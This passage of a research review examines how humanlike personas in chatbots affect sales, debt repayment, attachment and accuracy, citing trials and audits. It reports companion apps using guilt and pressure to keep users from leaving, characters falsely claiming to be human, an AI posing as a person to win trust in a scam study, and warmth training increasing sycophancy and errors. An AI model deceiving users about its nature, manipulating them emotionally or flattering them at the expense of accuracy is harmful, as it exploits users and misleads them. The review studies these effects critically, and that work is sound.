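Of the customers who saw none of the features, 2.6% completed the transaction, and the rate was 10.8 percentage points higher with all three. That would be a fivefold increase, but the experiment had only 323 customers, 27 of whom completed a transaction across all versions. About one in eight customers, or 40 people, would have seen each of these two versions, so the comparison is between roughly one completed transaction and five.

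Schanke and colleagues knew the sample was small, and the following summer they ran a simpler experiment with 546 people and only the social-presence feature. The feature raised the completion rate by about five percentage points (p = .046). This is better evidence, but the result is only just significant and has a confound. The humanlike chatbot opened with "Hi I'm Teddy", while the plain one introduced itself as "an automated service bot", so customers who got the humanlike one weren't told they were talking to a bot. Given what Luo and colleagues found, the missing notice might account for the whole gain.

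The chatbot with all three humanlike features also made customers much more sensitive to the size of the offer than the plain one did. The retailer normally offered $3.50 per item, and the experimenters randomly raised or lowered this amount. By the model's estimates, 12.6% of customers who met the humanlike chatbot accepted an average offer, compared with 1.7% of those who met the plain one. At 50 cents below average, the estimate was about 5% for both groups.

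The exact figures deserve little confidence. The same model implies that people who met the plain chatbot were more likely to accept lower offers than higher ones, a sign that the estimates rest on few transactions. The direction of the effect is still plausible. Schanke and colleagues suggest that an offer from something humanlike feels like a person's decision, so customers ask whether it is fair and start to negotiate. They cite experiments in which people rejected stingy offers from humans more often than from computers, but also one that found the opposite.

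If the effect is real, it complicates the worry that personas manipulate people, because a customer who becomes more alert to a poor offer is exercising judgement. Teddy would then help a company that offers a good price but do little for one that relies on charm to make up for a bad price.

### Angry customers

The laboratory experiments on names and wording did not show whether a persona makes an assistant's failures more damaging. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues tested this in *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions*, starting with records of nearly 35,000 chats between a mobile-phone company's chatbot and its customers. Among angry customers, a humanlike appearance was associated with lower satisfaction.

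The angriest customers may also have had the problems that were hardest to fix, so Crolic and colleagues ran four smaller experiments with simulated chats. In one, 419 angry participants dealt with a humanlike or a plain chatbot that either solved their problem or didn't. Participants thought worse of the company when the humanlike chatbot failed than when the plain one did, but the type of chatbot made no difference when the problem was solved.

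Expectancy violations theory predicts this pattern. In another of the experiments, the humanlike chatbot's failure to meet people's higher expectations made them less willing to buy from the company. Lowering expectations before the chat removed this effect. Crolic and colleagues suggest that a company could do this by having the chatbot describe itself as just a bot with a few tricks. Such a notice might lose a sale at the start of a conversation but preserve some goodwill when the conversation goes wrong. The experiments on sales calls could not measure the effect on goodwill.

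They also recommend detecting anger in advance and giving only calm customers the humanlike chatbot. This goes a little beyond their evidence. The penalty depended on the chatbot failing, so a company might do better to fix the failures. The outcomes were also ratings and intentions, and angry customers say they will take their business elsewhere more often than they actually do.

### Collecting debts

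Of these studies, Choi and colleagues' is the strongest test of compliance because it involves asking people for something they don't want to give. They studied a large Chinese consumer lender that phones borrowers who miss a payment. Human staff made some of the calls, and an AI made others in a voice that borrowers could easily recognise as synthetic. The researchers measured how much money was repaid, using data on more than 22 million overdue debts.

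In one of the study's two parts, the company ran an experiment on a random sample of borrowers with larger debts who had missed a payment for the second time. Half of them heard only from humans. The other half heard from the AI until humans took over on the sixth day after the due date.

By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 yuan less than humans for every 100 yuan overdue. Humans then took over the AI's calls and narrowed the gap to 2 yuan by day 10 and 0.8 yuan by day 30. The gap barely shrank after that, even after humans had been making the calls for almost a year.

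The other part relied on a company rule that left debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently and moved larger ones to humans by the sixth day. Borrowers who owe 299 yuan are much like those who owe 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the threshold should come from the callers. The AI collected 9 yuan less per 100 after a month and 5 yuan less after a year. The gap was widest for borrowers with poor credit scores. Choi and colleagues think that borrowers with good scores mostly need a reminder, which a machine can give, while the others need persuading.

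Humans also phoned more often, which could explain some of the difference, so Choi and colleagues looked at the first call that each borrower in the randomised experiment answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but they talked to it for 31 seconds less. With the AI, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Those who made a promise were also less likely to keep it if they had made it to the AI.

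Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, and less ashamed of breaking it. People may disclose more to a machine because it can't judge them, but for the same reason, those who owe money feel little moral pressure from it to repay.

The comparison doesn't isolate that mechanism. The AI sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and answered from a script, while human callers could improvise and earned more when they collected more. Long silences ended 22% of the AI's calls. Software upgrades, mainly to speech recognition and understanding, raised the amount it collected by the fifth day by up to 3 yuan per 100, so some of the shortfall came from the AI's poor conversational ability rather than borrowers' attitudes to machines.

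The lasting effects are harder to attribute to clumsiness. When the first call came from an inexperienced human, or at a weekend, the loss disappeared within days. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments. Choi and colleagues interpret this as alienation from the company. A simpler explanation is that borrowers may have worried less about missing another payment because they expected only a few more calls from the AI. The company generally kept them in the same group when they fell behind again.

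This experiment didn't vary any persona cue, so it can't show what effect a warmer voice or a human name would have had. It does show that measures taken during a call can mislead, because people kept their promises to an AI less often than their promises to a person. Xu and colleagues and *Does Bot Gender Matter?* both rely on what people told the caller.

### Chinese companies and scripted callers

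Much of this evidence comes from Chinese firms, including the freight platform and the lender. Habits around unsolicited calls and the consequences of unpaid debt differ elsewhere. For instance, borrowers who defaulted on the lender's loans could find it harder to book a hotel without a deposit.

The technology is a bigger limitation because it is dated and most of these chatbots followed scripts. Schanke and colleagues ran their experiments in 2018 and 2019, the freight calls took place no later than 2022, and the debts that Choi and colleagues followed had entered collection before December 2022. An "um" may have helped a stilted older voice more than it would help a current one, which already pauses and hesitates convincingly. Current systems should also fail less often, which would reduce the penalty that Crolic and colleagues found. But a model that can answer an unexpected objection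 has more ways to persuade than a script does.

Trials with newer systems suggest that the gap between AI and human callers has narrowed for some tasks. In the interview experiment, the AI interviewer Anna, which ran on a language model, did at least as well as human recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel report in a 2026 revision of their paper that the workers hired through AI interviews were no less productive. However, applicants want to give an interviewer information, so these results don't show that AI has become better at getting money from reluctant people.

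*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's company, on 100 live websites with 14.8 million visitors. The websites earned 10% more revenue per visitor with the agent than without it. On 20 sites with staffed live chat, 11.26% of people who engaged with the agent bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with human staff. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but it randomised visitors on a scale few academic researchers could match.

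The trial also compared Javo with a general-purpose model that had the same interface, product information and safety limits. Among visitors who engaged, Javo's conversion rate was 21.6% higher in relative terms. Because the interface was the same, the difference must come from what the two agents wrote, which includes their manner as well as their sales technique. Part of it could also come from who chose to engage, if one agent's opening message attracted visitors who were already more likely to buy.

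Neither trial varied a name, a voice or any other single cue, so the field evidence on persona cues still comes mainly from older systems. *Justification for AI Use* (2025), a small trial registered by researchers at the University of Cologne, tests notices in a newer AI voice system that handles entire customer calls. It compares a neutral introductory sentence with a different framing and measures whether customers engage more. Calls were scheduled to run until the end of December 2025.

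## Trials that followed users for a week or more

Most experiments described so far covered only a single conversation or phone call. Someone who uses an assistant every day may react to its persona differently after a month, and the theories differ on whether the initial reaction should persist, fade or grow.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial to test this, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

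The researchers varied how relationship-seeking the model was, meaning how hard it tried to form a social bond. A strongly relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have had personal experiences, confided in people and showed a personal interest in them. They also randomised whether people discussed their personal lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

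### An adjustable dose of persona

Earlier experimenters mostly set a chatbot's manner with written instructions. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, an adjustable push on the model's internal activity. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add at one layer while the model is running. If *h* is the model's activity at that layer and *v* is the steering vector, the steered activity is:

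*h* + λ*v*

The multiplier λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at λ = 1 it gets the full push towards relationship-seeking, and at λ = −1 an equal push in the opposite direction makes it cold and formal. The trial used five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from 2024.

To find *v*, Kirk and colleagues had AI models generate about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely.

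An instruction such as "be fairly warm" does not specify an exact amount of warmth, and a model may treat "fairly warm" and "very warm" almost alike. Researchers set the strength of a steering vector with a number, λ, and can halve the strength by halving λ. Each one-unit increase in λ raised Llama's relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale scored by another AI model. Equivalent steps in written instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. Some of the gap may come from differences between the models rather than from the method.

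Users can also get an instructed model to drop its manner by asking. When simulated users requested a different style mid-conversation, such as acting more like a tool, the instructed models' scores moved by about four points, while the steered model's moved by less than a quarter of a point. That test used doses of ±1.5, slightly stronger than any in the trial. The unsteered Llama changed style as easily as the instructed models, so Kirk and colleagues mainly compared the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

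That comparison is between a warm model and one that the researchers made colder than usual. A company that makes an ordinary assistant a little friendlier should expect a smaller difference.

Steering the model to be more sociable also raised its score on a test of sycophancy, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. People who got the warmer versions therefore probably also got more agreement and flattery, and the trial can't separate the effects of these from the effects of warmth.

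### Liking the AI less and missing it more

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19, so people's boredom with the first narrowed the gap about as much as their growing tolerance of the second.

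Ratings of helpfulness, however, didn't differ between warm and cold versions at any stage, which matches the one-session finding that humanlike design doesn't change judgements of competence.

People grew more attached to the warm versions even as the appeal of those versions declined. Every Friday they rated a set of statements from 0 to 100. Averaged over the month, relationship-seeking raised their answers by these amounts:

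| Measure | What people rated | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or tool | Whether they saw the AI more as a friend than as a tool | 14.48 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | 10.34 |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.04 |
| Reliance | Wishing to consult the AI between sessions, and having used its information or advice | 2.71 |
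| Self-disclosure | Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.47 |

The effects on how people saw the AI were several times larger than the effects on reliance and self-disclosure, both of which only just reached significance (p = .04). The self-disclosure item measures comfort, so it can't show that anyone disclosed more to a warm model. Comfort was high with every version, averaging 68 out of 100.

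The topic of conversation affected both reliance and comfort with disclosure more than the persona did. Compared with discussing policy, discussing personal matters raised reliance by 8.61 points and comfort with disclosure by 6.66. For reliance, the gap widened from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of this is unsurprising, since people who spend a month debating policy have little occasion to share personal thoughts or receive advice worth following. But a plain assistant that people consult about personal matters could end up with more influence than a charming one that they ask for routine information.

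Separation distress rose by about two points per week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the model. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points per week. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a distinction from research on addiction, where people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

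The trial also measured attachment through behavior. At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Their wage was fixed, so they weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. After the month of conversations, 44% chose to say goodbye.

The rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions (p = .39). Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one, which narrowed the gap between the warm and cold averages. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. The questionnaires therefore give clearer evidence than users' behaviour that a warm persona creates attachment.

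A month of using relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on people's psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard scales for depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social connection. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. The estimate for social health was 0.04, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.10. These limits are half of a conventionally small effect or less. Conversations with the warm versions improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than conversations with the cold ones, but that benefit also shrank over the month.

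### The dose curve

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked when relationship-seeking was set to λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people feel at robots that look almost human. People may be put off by a machine that claims a childhood and professes affection.

The average of the two warm doses therefore understates the effect of the more appealing one. But the trial tested only five doses, so the true peak could be some distance above or below 0.5.

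To find where ordinary models fall on the curve, Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. Relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points per year on the ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28 (plausible range 0.22 to 0.39).

Kirk and colleagues consider the median model's position close to the dose with the greatest impact. It is only slightly closer to 0.5 than to 0, and the bottom of the range is closer to 0. The trend is more informative than the position. A rise of 0.95 points corresponds to about 0.4 units of λ, so at the same pace the median model would have reached the peak in roughly six months. The scores come from single replies to test prompts, and a company's instructions can make the same model warmer or colder in a product.

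Developers often train models on people's ratings of short exchanges, when relationship-seeking is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overestimate how much people will like the behaviour after weeks of use. The dose curve also suggests that a developer who tuned a model for engagement would have reason to stop increasing relationship-seeking before it became off-putting, but would stop at about the dose that produces the most attachment.

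### One more person in every 23

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed over the month, because averages can hide a minority who respond differently. Liking and separation distress rose together in 45.2% of people and fell together in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but missed it less, and the remaining 23.0% showed the reverse pattern, liking it less but missing it more, which they treat as a possible sign of dependency.

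They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm (relationship-seeking) model instead of a cold (relationship-avoiding) one, one more showed this last pattern, or about 43 more per 1,000 users. The published odds ratio of 1.28 implies that about 210 of every 1,000 people would show the pattern with a cold model and about 253 with a warm one. Most of those who showed it with a warm model would therefore have shown it with a cold one too. For people who discussed personal topics with a warm model, compared with those who debated policy with a cold one, the estimate was one more person in every 11, or about 91 more per 1,000.

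The category is much broader than dependency in the ordinary sense because it includes anyone whose sadness rose while their liking fell, even by a point or two. Differences between the groups also partly follow from the average changes. Sadness rose in every group, while liking fell with the warm models and rose with the cold ones, so more users of the warm models than of the cold ones would fall into this category even if no one had an unusual reaction. The evidence for the one-in-23 figure is also fairly weak (p = .025 on a one-sided test, or about .05 on the usual two-sided one).

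Kirk and colleagues call the figure a "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology. The harm is hypothetical, since warm models did not worsen psychosocial health on average. The figure would be more worrying if later research showed that people with this pattern went on to neglect their friends or spend more than they could afford on an AI companion.

### One conversation or a month of them

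Some participants talked to the model only once and answered the follow-up survey a month later. Among them, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version were 1.29 points keener on future AI companionship than the others, a difference that was not significant. Among people who had four weeks of conversations, the difference was 5.83 points. Similarly, a warm model raised people's belief that AI systems are actually conscious by 4.93 points after a month, compared with a non-significant 0.88 points after one conversation.

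Repetition or timing could explain the difference between the daily and one-time users. The daily users answered the survey on the day of their last conversation, whereas the one-time users had not spoken to the model for weeks. A single conversation might have shifted the one-time users' views for only an afternoon. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to survey the daily users again after a month without the AI.

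The goodbye task avoids this problem because both groups did it straight after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues report that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month, but this figure is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, about 28% did after one session, which makes people about 1.6 times as likely to say it after a month. The researchers also ran the two studies separately and did not randomly assign people between them, though both drew on the same pool of participants.

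In this trial, the charm of a warm persona faded, as the novelty account predicts, while attachment grew. Fabes and colleagues suggested that responses might grow because a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, but memory made almost no difference to attachment, even though people could easily tell whether the model remembered them. People still found relationship-seeking versions without memory more personalised than cold ones, perhaps because they took a warm manner as a sign that the model knew them.

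A one-session test would therefore have overstated how much people keep enjoying a warm persona and missed most of the evidence about attachment. It would have measured helpfulness accurately, since that never changed.

Because the participants were paid to turn up, the trial can't show whether a warm persona makes people use an assistant more. Its published results also don't show whether people comply more with a warm model's requests, because reliance was self-reported and following an AI's advice about sleep is different from doing something for the AI's benefit. Kirk and colleagues also had people discuss moral dilemmas, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and staying in the study, and plan to report those results separately. They did not report testing compliance with requests that would harm the user or serve the AI's interests.

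### Voice, and how much people talk

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They let people decide how much to use the chatbot.

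The voices differed in their instructions, which Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The engaging voice was told to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice was told to be formal and efficient and to keep the same tone whatever the user felt.

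Neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. In an earlier version of the abstract, the voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but lost that advantage among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. The revised abstract omits this claim.

If the groups were equal in size, each format had about 327 people, enough for a simple comparison to reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, but smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. The engaging voice may also have been a weak manipulation, since written instructions changed GPT-4o's behavior little in Kirk and colleagues' tests. It had some effect, though, because Fang and colleagues found differences in how the chatbot behaved.

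People who chose to talk to the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. People who trusted it more and found it more socially attractive also depended on it more.

These are correlations, even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not how many minutes people used the chatbot. Someone going through a divorce might talk to a chatbot for an hour a day and grow lonelier over the month, and the divorce could explain both. The persona might also increase use, which might then cause harm, but then the engaging voice should have produced at least slightly worse outcomes than the neutral one, and the trial found no significant sign of this.

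Randomising AI use is a better way to measure its effects. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = .03), and saw more people in person. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change.

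Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because about 76% of the two-week group answered that survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, and the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical work, and over a fifth had never used AI socially. While going without AI, some asked friends or colleagues things they said they would otherwise have asked it. An assistant with no persona could also displace such contact, so removing a persona might not restore it. Giving up AI helped heavy and light users about equally, which fits poorly with the idea that harm rises with daily use, but it helped people with older accounts more.

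### Companions and flattery

Companion chatbots have the most elaborate personas, but few trials have randomly assigned people to use one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A trial of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so its null result is far less precise than the one from Kirk and colleagues.

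People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships. This fits the theory that loneliness and a need for contact encourage anthropomorphism. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this pattern may be cause for concern, but their main measure of impact ignored direction, so someone who said the chatbot had greatly helped their friendships got the same score as someone who said it had greatly harmed them. The experiment also didn't vary how humanlike Replika seemed, so the people who saw it as humanlike might have been more easily affected by anything.

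The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later. Kirk's participants wanted to see the AI again when asked on the last day of the trial, but people who feel that way may not be using an AI a month later.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report clearer social effects from a three-week trial, though they varied how readily the model agreed with users, not a companion's character. Users of the model that readily affirmed their views became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they grew less satisfied with their real social lives. Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them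 feel most understood, not because its advice was better.

Kirk and colleagues' steering also made their model more sycophantic, so agreement may account for some of the attachment they attribute to relationship-seeking. If so, a developer could reduce attachment by training the model to disagree when it should, while keeping the jokes and the friendly tone. A trial that varied warmth and agreement separately would test this.

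The evidence on use lasting longer than a month is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service with many invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people accounted for this link in the statistical model. Nearly two-thirds of the original users didn't return, and although the researchers adjusted for this, no adjustment can establish what happened to them. Some users may also have kept up with their AI companions because their friendships were already weakening.

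### A week of messages from a supposed human

The clearest measure of compliance in a longer trial comes from research on romance-baiting scams, in which criminals build an emotional bond with someone over weeks of messages and then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether an AI could gain trust in the same way. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI.

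Volunteers reported more overall trust in the AI than in the human partner (p = .007), and the differences were clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. They also sent the AI most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% installed it for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

Those percentages represent ten people who complied with the AI and four who complied with the human. Everyone received both requests, so whether the gap could be due to chance depends on how many people complied with both. An exact test gives a p-value of about .03 if all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about .18 if none of them did. The apps also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful.

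The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who took part during their normal working day. The AI always had time to ask another question, which gave it an advantage over them that it might not have over a professional fraudster. The trial also can't show how many people would have stopped replying to a stranger, because ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew and the rest had agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

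Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The volunteers thought the AI was human, so the result is weak evidence about an assistant that users know is a machine. Kirk's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and a warm persona raised their reliance by less than three points out of 100. In sales calls, too, chatbots did best when they didn't identify themselves as chatbots. A fair test of the persona alone would give the same week of friendly messages to people who knew their partner was an AI, then ask them to install the same app.

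## Audits of products and reports of harm

In the romance-scam trial, researchers built the persona themselves. To learn how commercial personas behave, researchers have to audit products, which means repeatedly sending each one the same kinds of message and recording the replies. An audit measures what a product does but not how it affects users, so it is most useful alongside an experiment.

### Replies to a goodbye

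*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited what companion chatbots write when a user tries to leave. Across three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell from the user before leaving, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. Companies that earn money from advertising and subscriptions have a reason to exploit these farewells.

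For the audit, GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six apps, and two of them judged which replies were emotionally manipulative:

| App | Replies judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
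| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. The average falls to 31% with Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation that was included as a contrast. The abstract calls the farewells "real", but only the apps' replies to them were real.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Replies also implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13%, the character restrained the user within the story, for example by grabbing an arm, and 3% ignored the goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.

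The two judges almost always agreed, but this shows only that they applied the same definition. That definition counts "You're leaving already?" as manipulation, although friends often say it to each other. Without the mildest category, which includes that reply, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulation. "I exist solely for you" is a clearer case because it plays on the user's guilt over an invented injury.

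De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's clean record as a sign that a company's aims shape its chatbot's behaviour, but one app is weak evidence for that. On Character.AI, users create the characters, and one written as a jealous lover may pressure people to stay, whatever the company intended. The company still decides what its characters may do when someone wants to leave.

The audit took place by May 2025 and covered only companion apps. Kirk and colleagues' scores for 100 models suggest that ordinary models were also becoming more relationship-seeking by then, but the scores measured that general tendency, not how models respond when a user says goodbye.

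### How long people stayed, and how they felt

To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then leave at any time or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
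|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated whether they would consider giving up the app.

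All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The abstract reports that engagement increased by "up to 14×". This must refer to the number of messages, although the published averages give a ratio of nearly 16. The time people stayed rose sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

Part of this increase comes from how people normally converse, since "I want to say one more thing" invites the answer "What is it?", while "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer. A reply that asked a neutral question, such as whether the user wanted a summary of the chat, would have been a better comparison. The experiment shows that a chatbot can keep people in a chat longer by giving them something to respond to, but it's less clear how much the emotional pressure added.

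In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the "one more thing" reply were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye (about 68 points against 51 out of 100). They didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did, so enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The reply had the same effect whether they had been chatting for five minutes or fifteen.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving. In 43% they did so politely or otherwise softened their answer, and in 15% they objected, for example by calling the chatbot creepy. These people knew that Jessie was an AI, and their politeness resembles the politeness to machines that Reeves and Nass reported.

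Readers disliked the needy and coercive replies. They rated the "one more thing" teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit over it. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore remove replies in which a character grabs the user, but keep the teaser.

The teaser depends least on a persona, since a shopping website could use it too. "I need you" makes sense only from a character with feelings, and it kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. It might work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, which is plausible given the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured at the end of a month. A fifteen-minute conversation with Jessie is too short to test this.

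### Characters that claim to be human

In November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a legal scholar at the University of Leicester, asked chatbots on five companion services whether they were human. Phillips quotes their answers in *The Ticker Tape*. On Character.AI, a time traveller character answered "Yes, I am", and an Oscar Wilde character claimed to feel pain and joy. A character on Nastia called itself "fully flesh and blood" and asked whether the user had been talking to "some sketchy characters". Chatbots on Nomi and Kindroid also claimed to be human, with some hedging. Pi said it was an AI, and another Nastia character said it was "not quite human".

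The seven conversations show that companion services were still allowing such claims in late 2026, and the two Nastia characters show that the answer can vary within one service. Seven conversations are too few to show how common the claims are.

Some of these answers are less deceptive than they look, because someone who chooses to talk to Oscar Wilde knows that Wilde is dead and may want the character to stay in role. The Nastia character's answer is more worrying because nothing in it suggests a story, and the character teases the user for being suspicious. An audit could separate play from deception by asking the question twice, the second time adding that the user has stopped role-playing and wants a true answer.

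### Warmth changes the answers

The two pharmacy assistants in the opening example gave identical advice, but a company that trained a model to sound like Maya couldn't count on its advice staying the same. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to make them warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

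The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of test questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The rise reported in the abstract, 10 to 30 points, is higher than the average for any of the four sets. Those figures presumably come from particular models under particular conditions, and the average of 7.4 points is a better guide.

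The gap also depended on what the user wrote. When the user stated a false belief with the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals, and 12.1 points more when the user also expressed an emotion. Sadness widened the gap more than any other single emotion or circumstance that Ibrahim and colleagues added to the questions, from 7.4 points with nothing added to 11.9. A frightened or unhappy customer may be the one who most needs a correction, but would be less likely to get it from a warm model.

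In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's research summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models dismiss the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer one might begin by calling it "an interesting response".

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. For the most persuasive check, the researchers trained models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better.

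The experiment doesn't show which part of warmth causes the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues counted empathy, informal language and "validating language" as warmth. Validating someone is close to agreeing with them, so the training may have taught agreement along with friendliness. They checked the rewriting on a sample of 50 messages, which might not reveal a slight softening of corrections across thousands of replies. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though they haven't tested whether that would preserve accuracy.

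Developers can also make a model warm through written instructions, as most companies with a branded assistant would. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in three models and found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy, though one model's accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. All five models in the study date from 2024, and current ones may handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy better.

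These results suggest that a persona can do harm even if it has no persuasive power of its own. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that friendlier design didn't make people trust a chatbot more. But if warmth makes the advice worse and trust stays the same, people end up relying on a less reliable source without noticing.

### Big sis Billie

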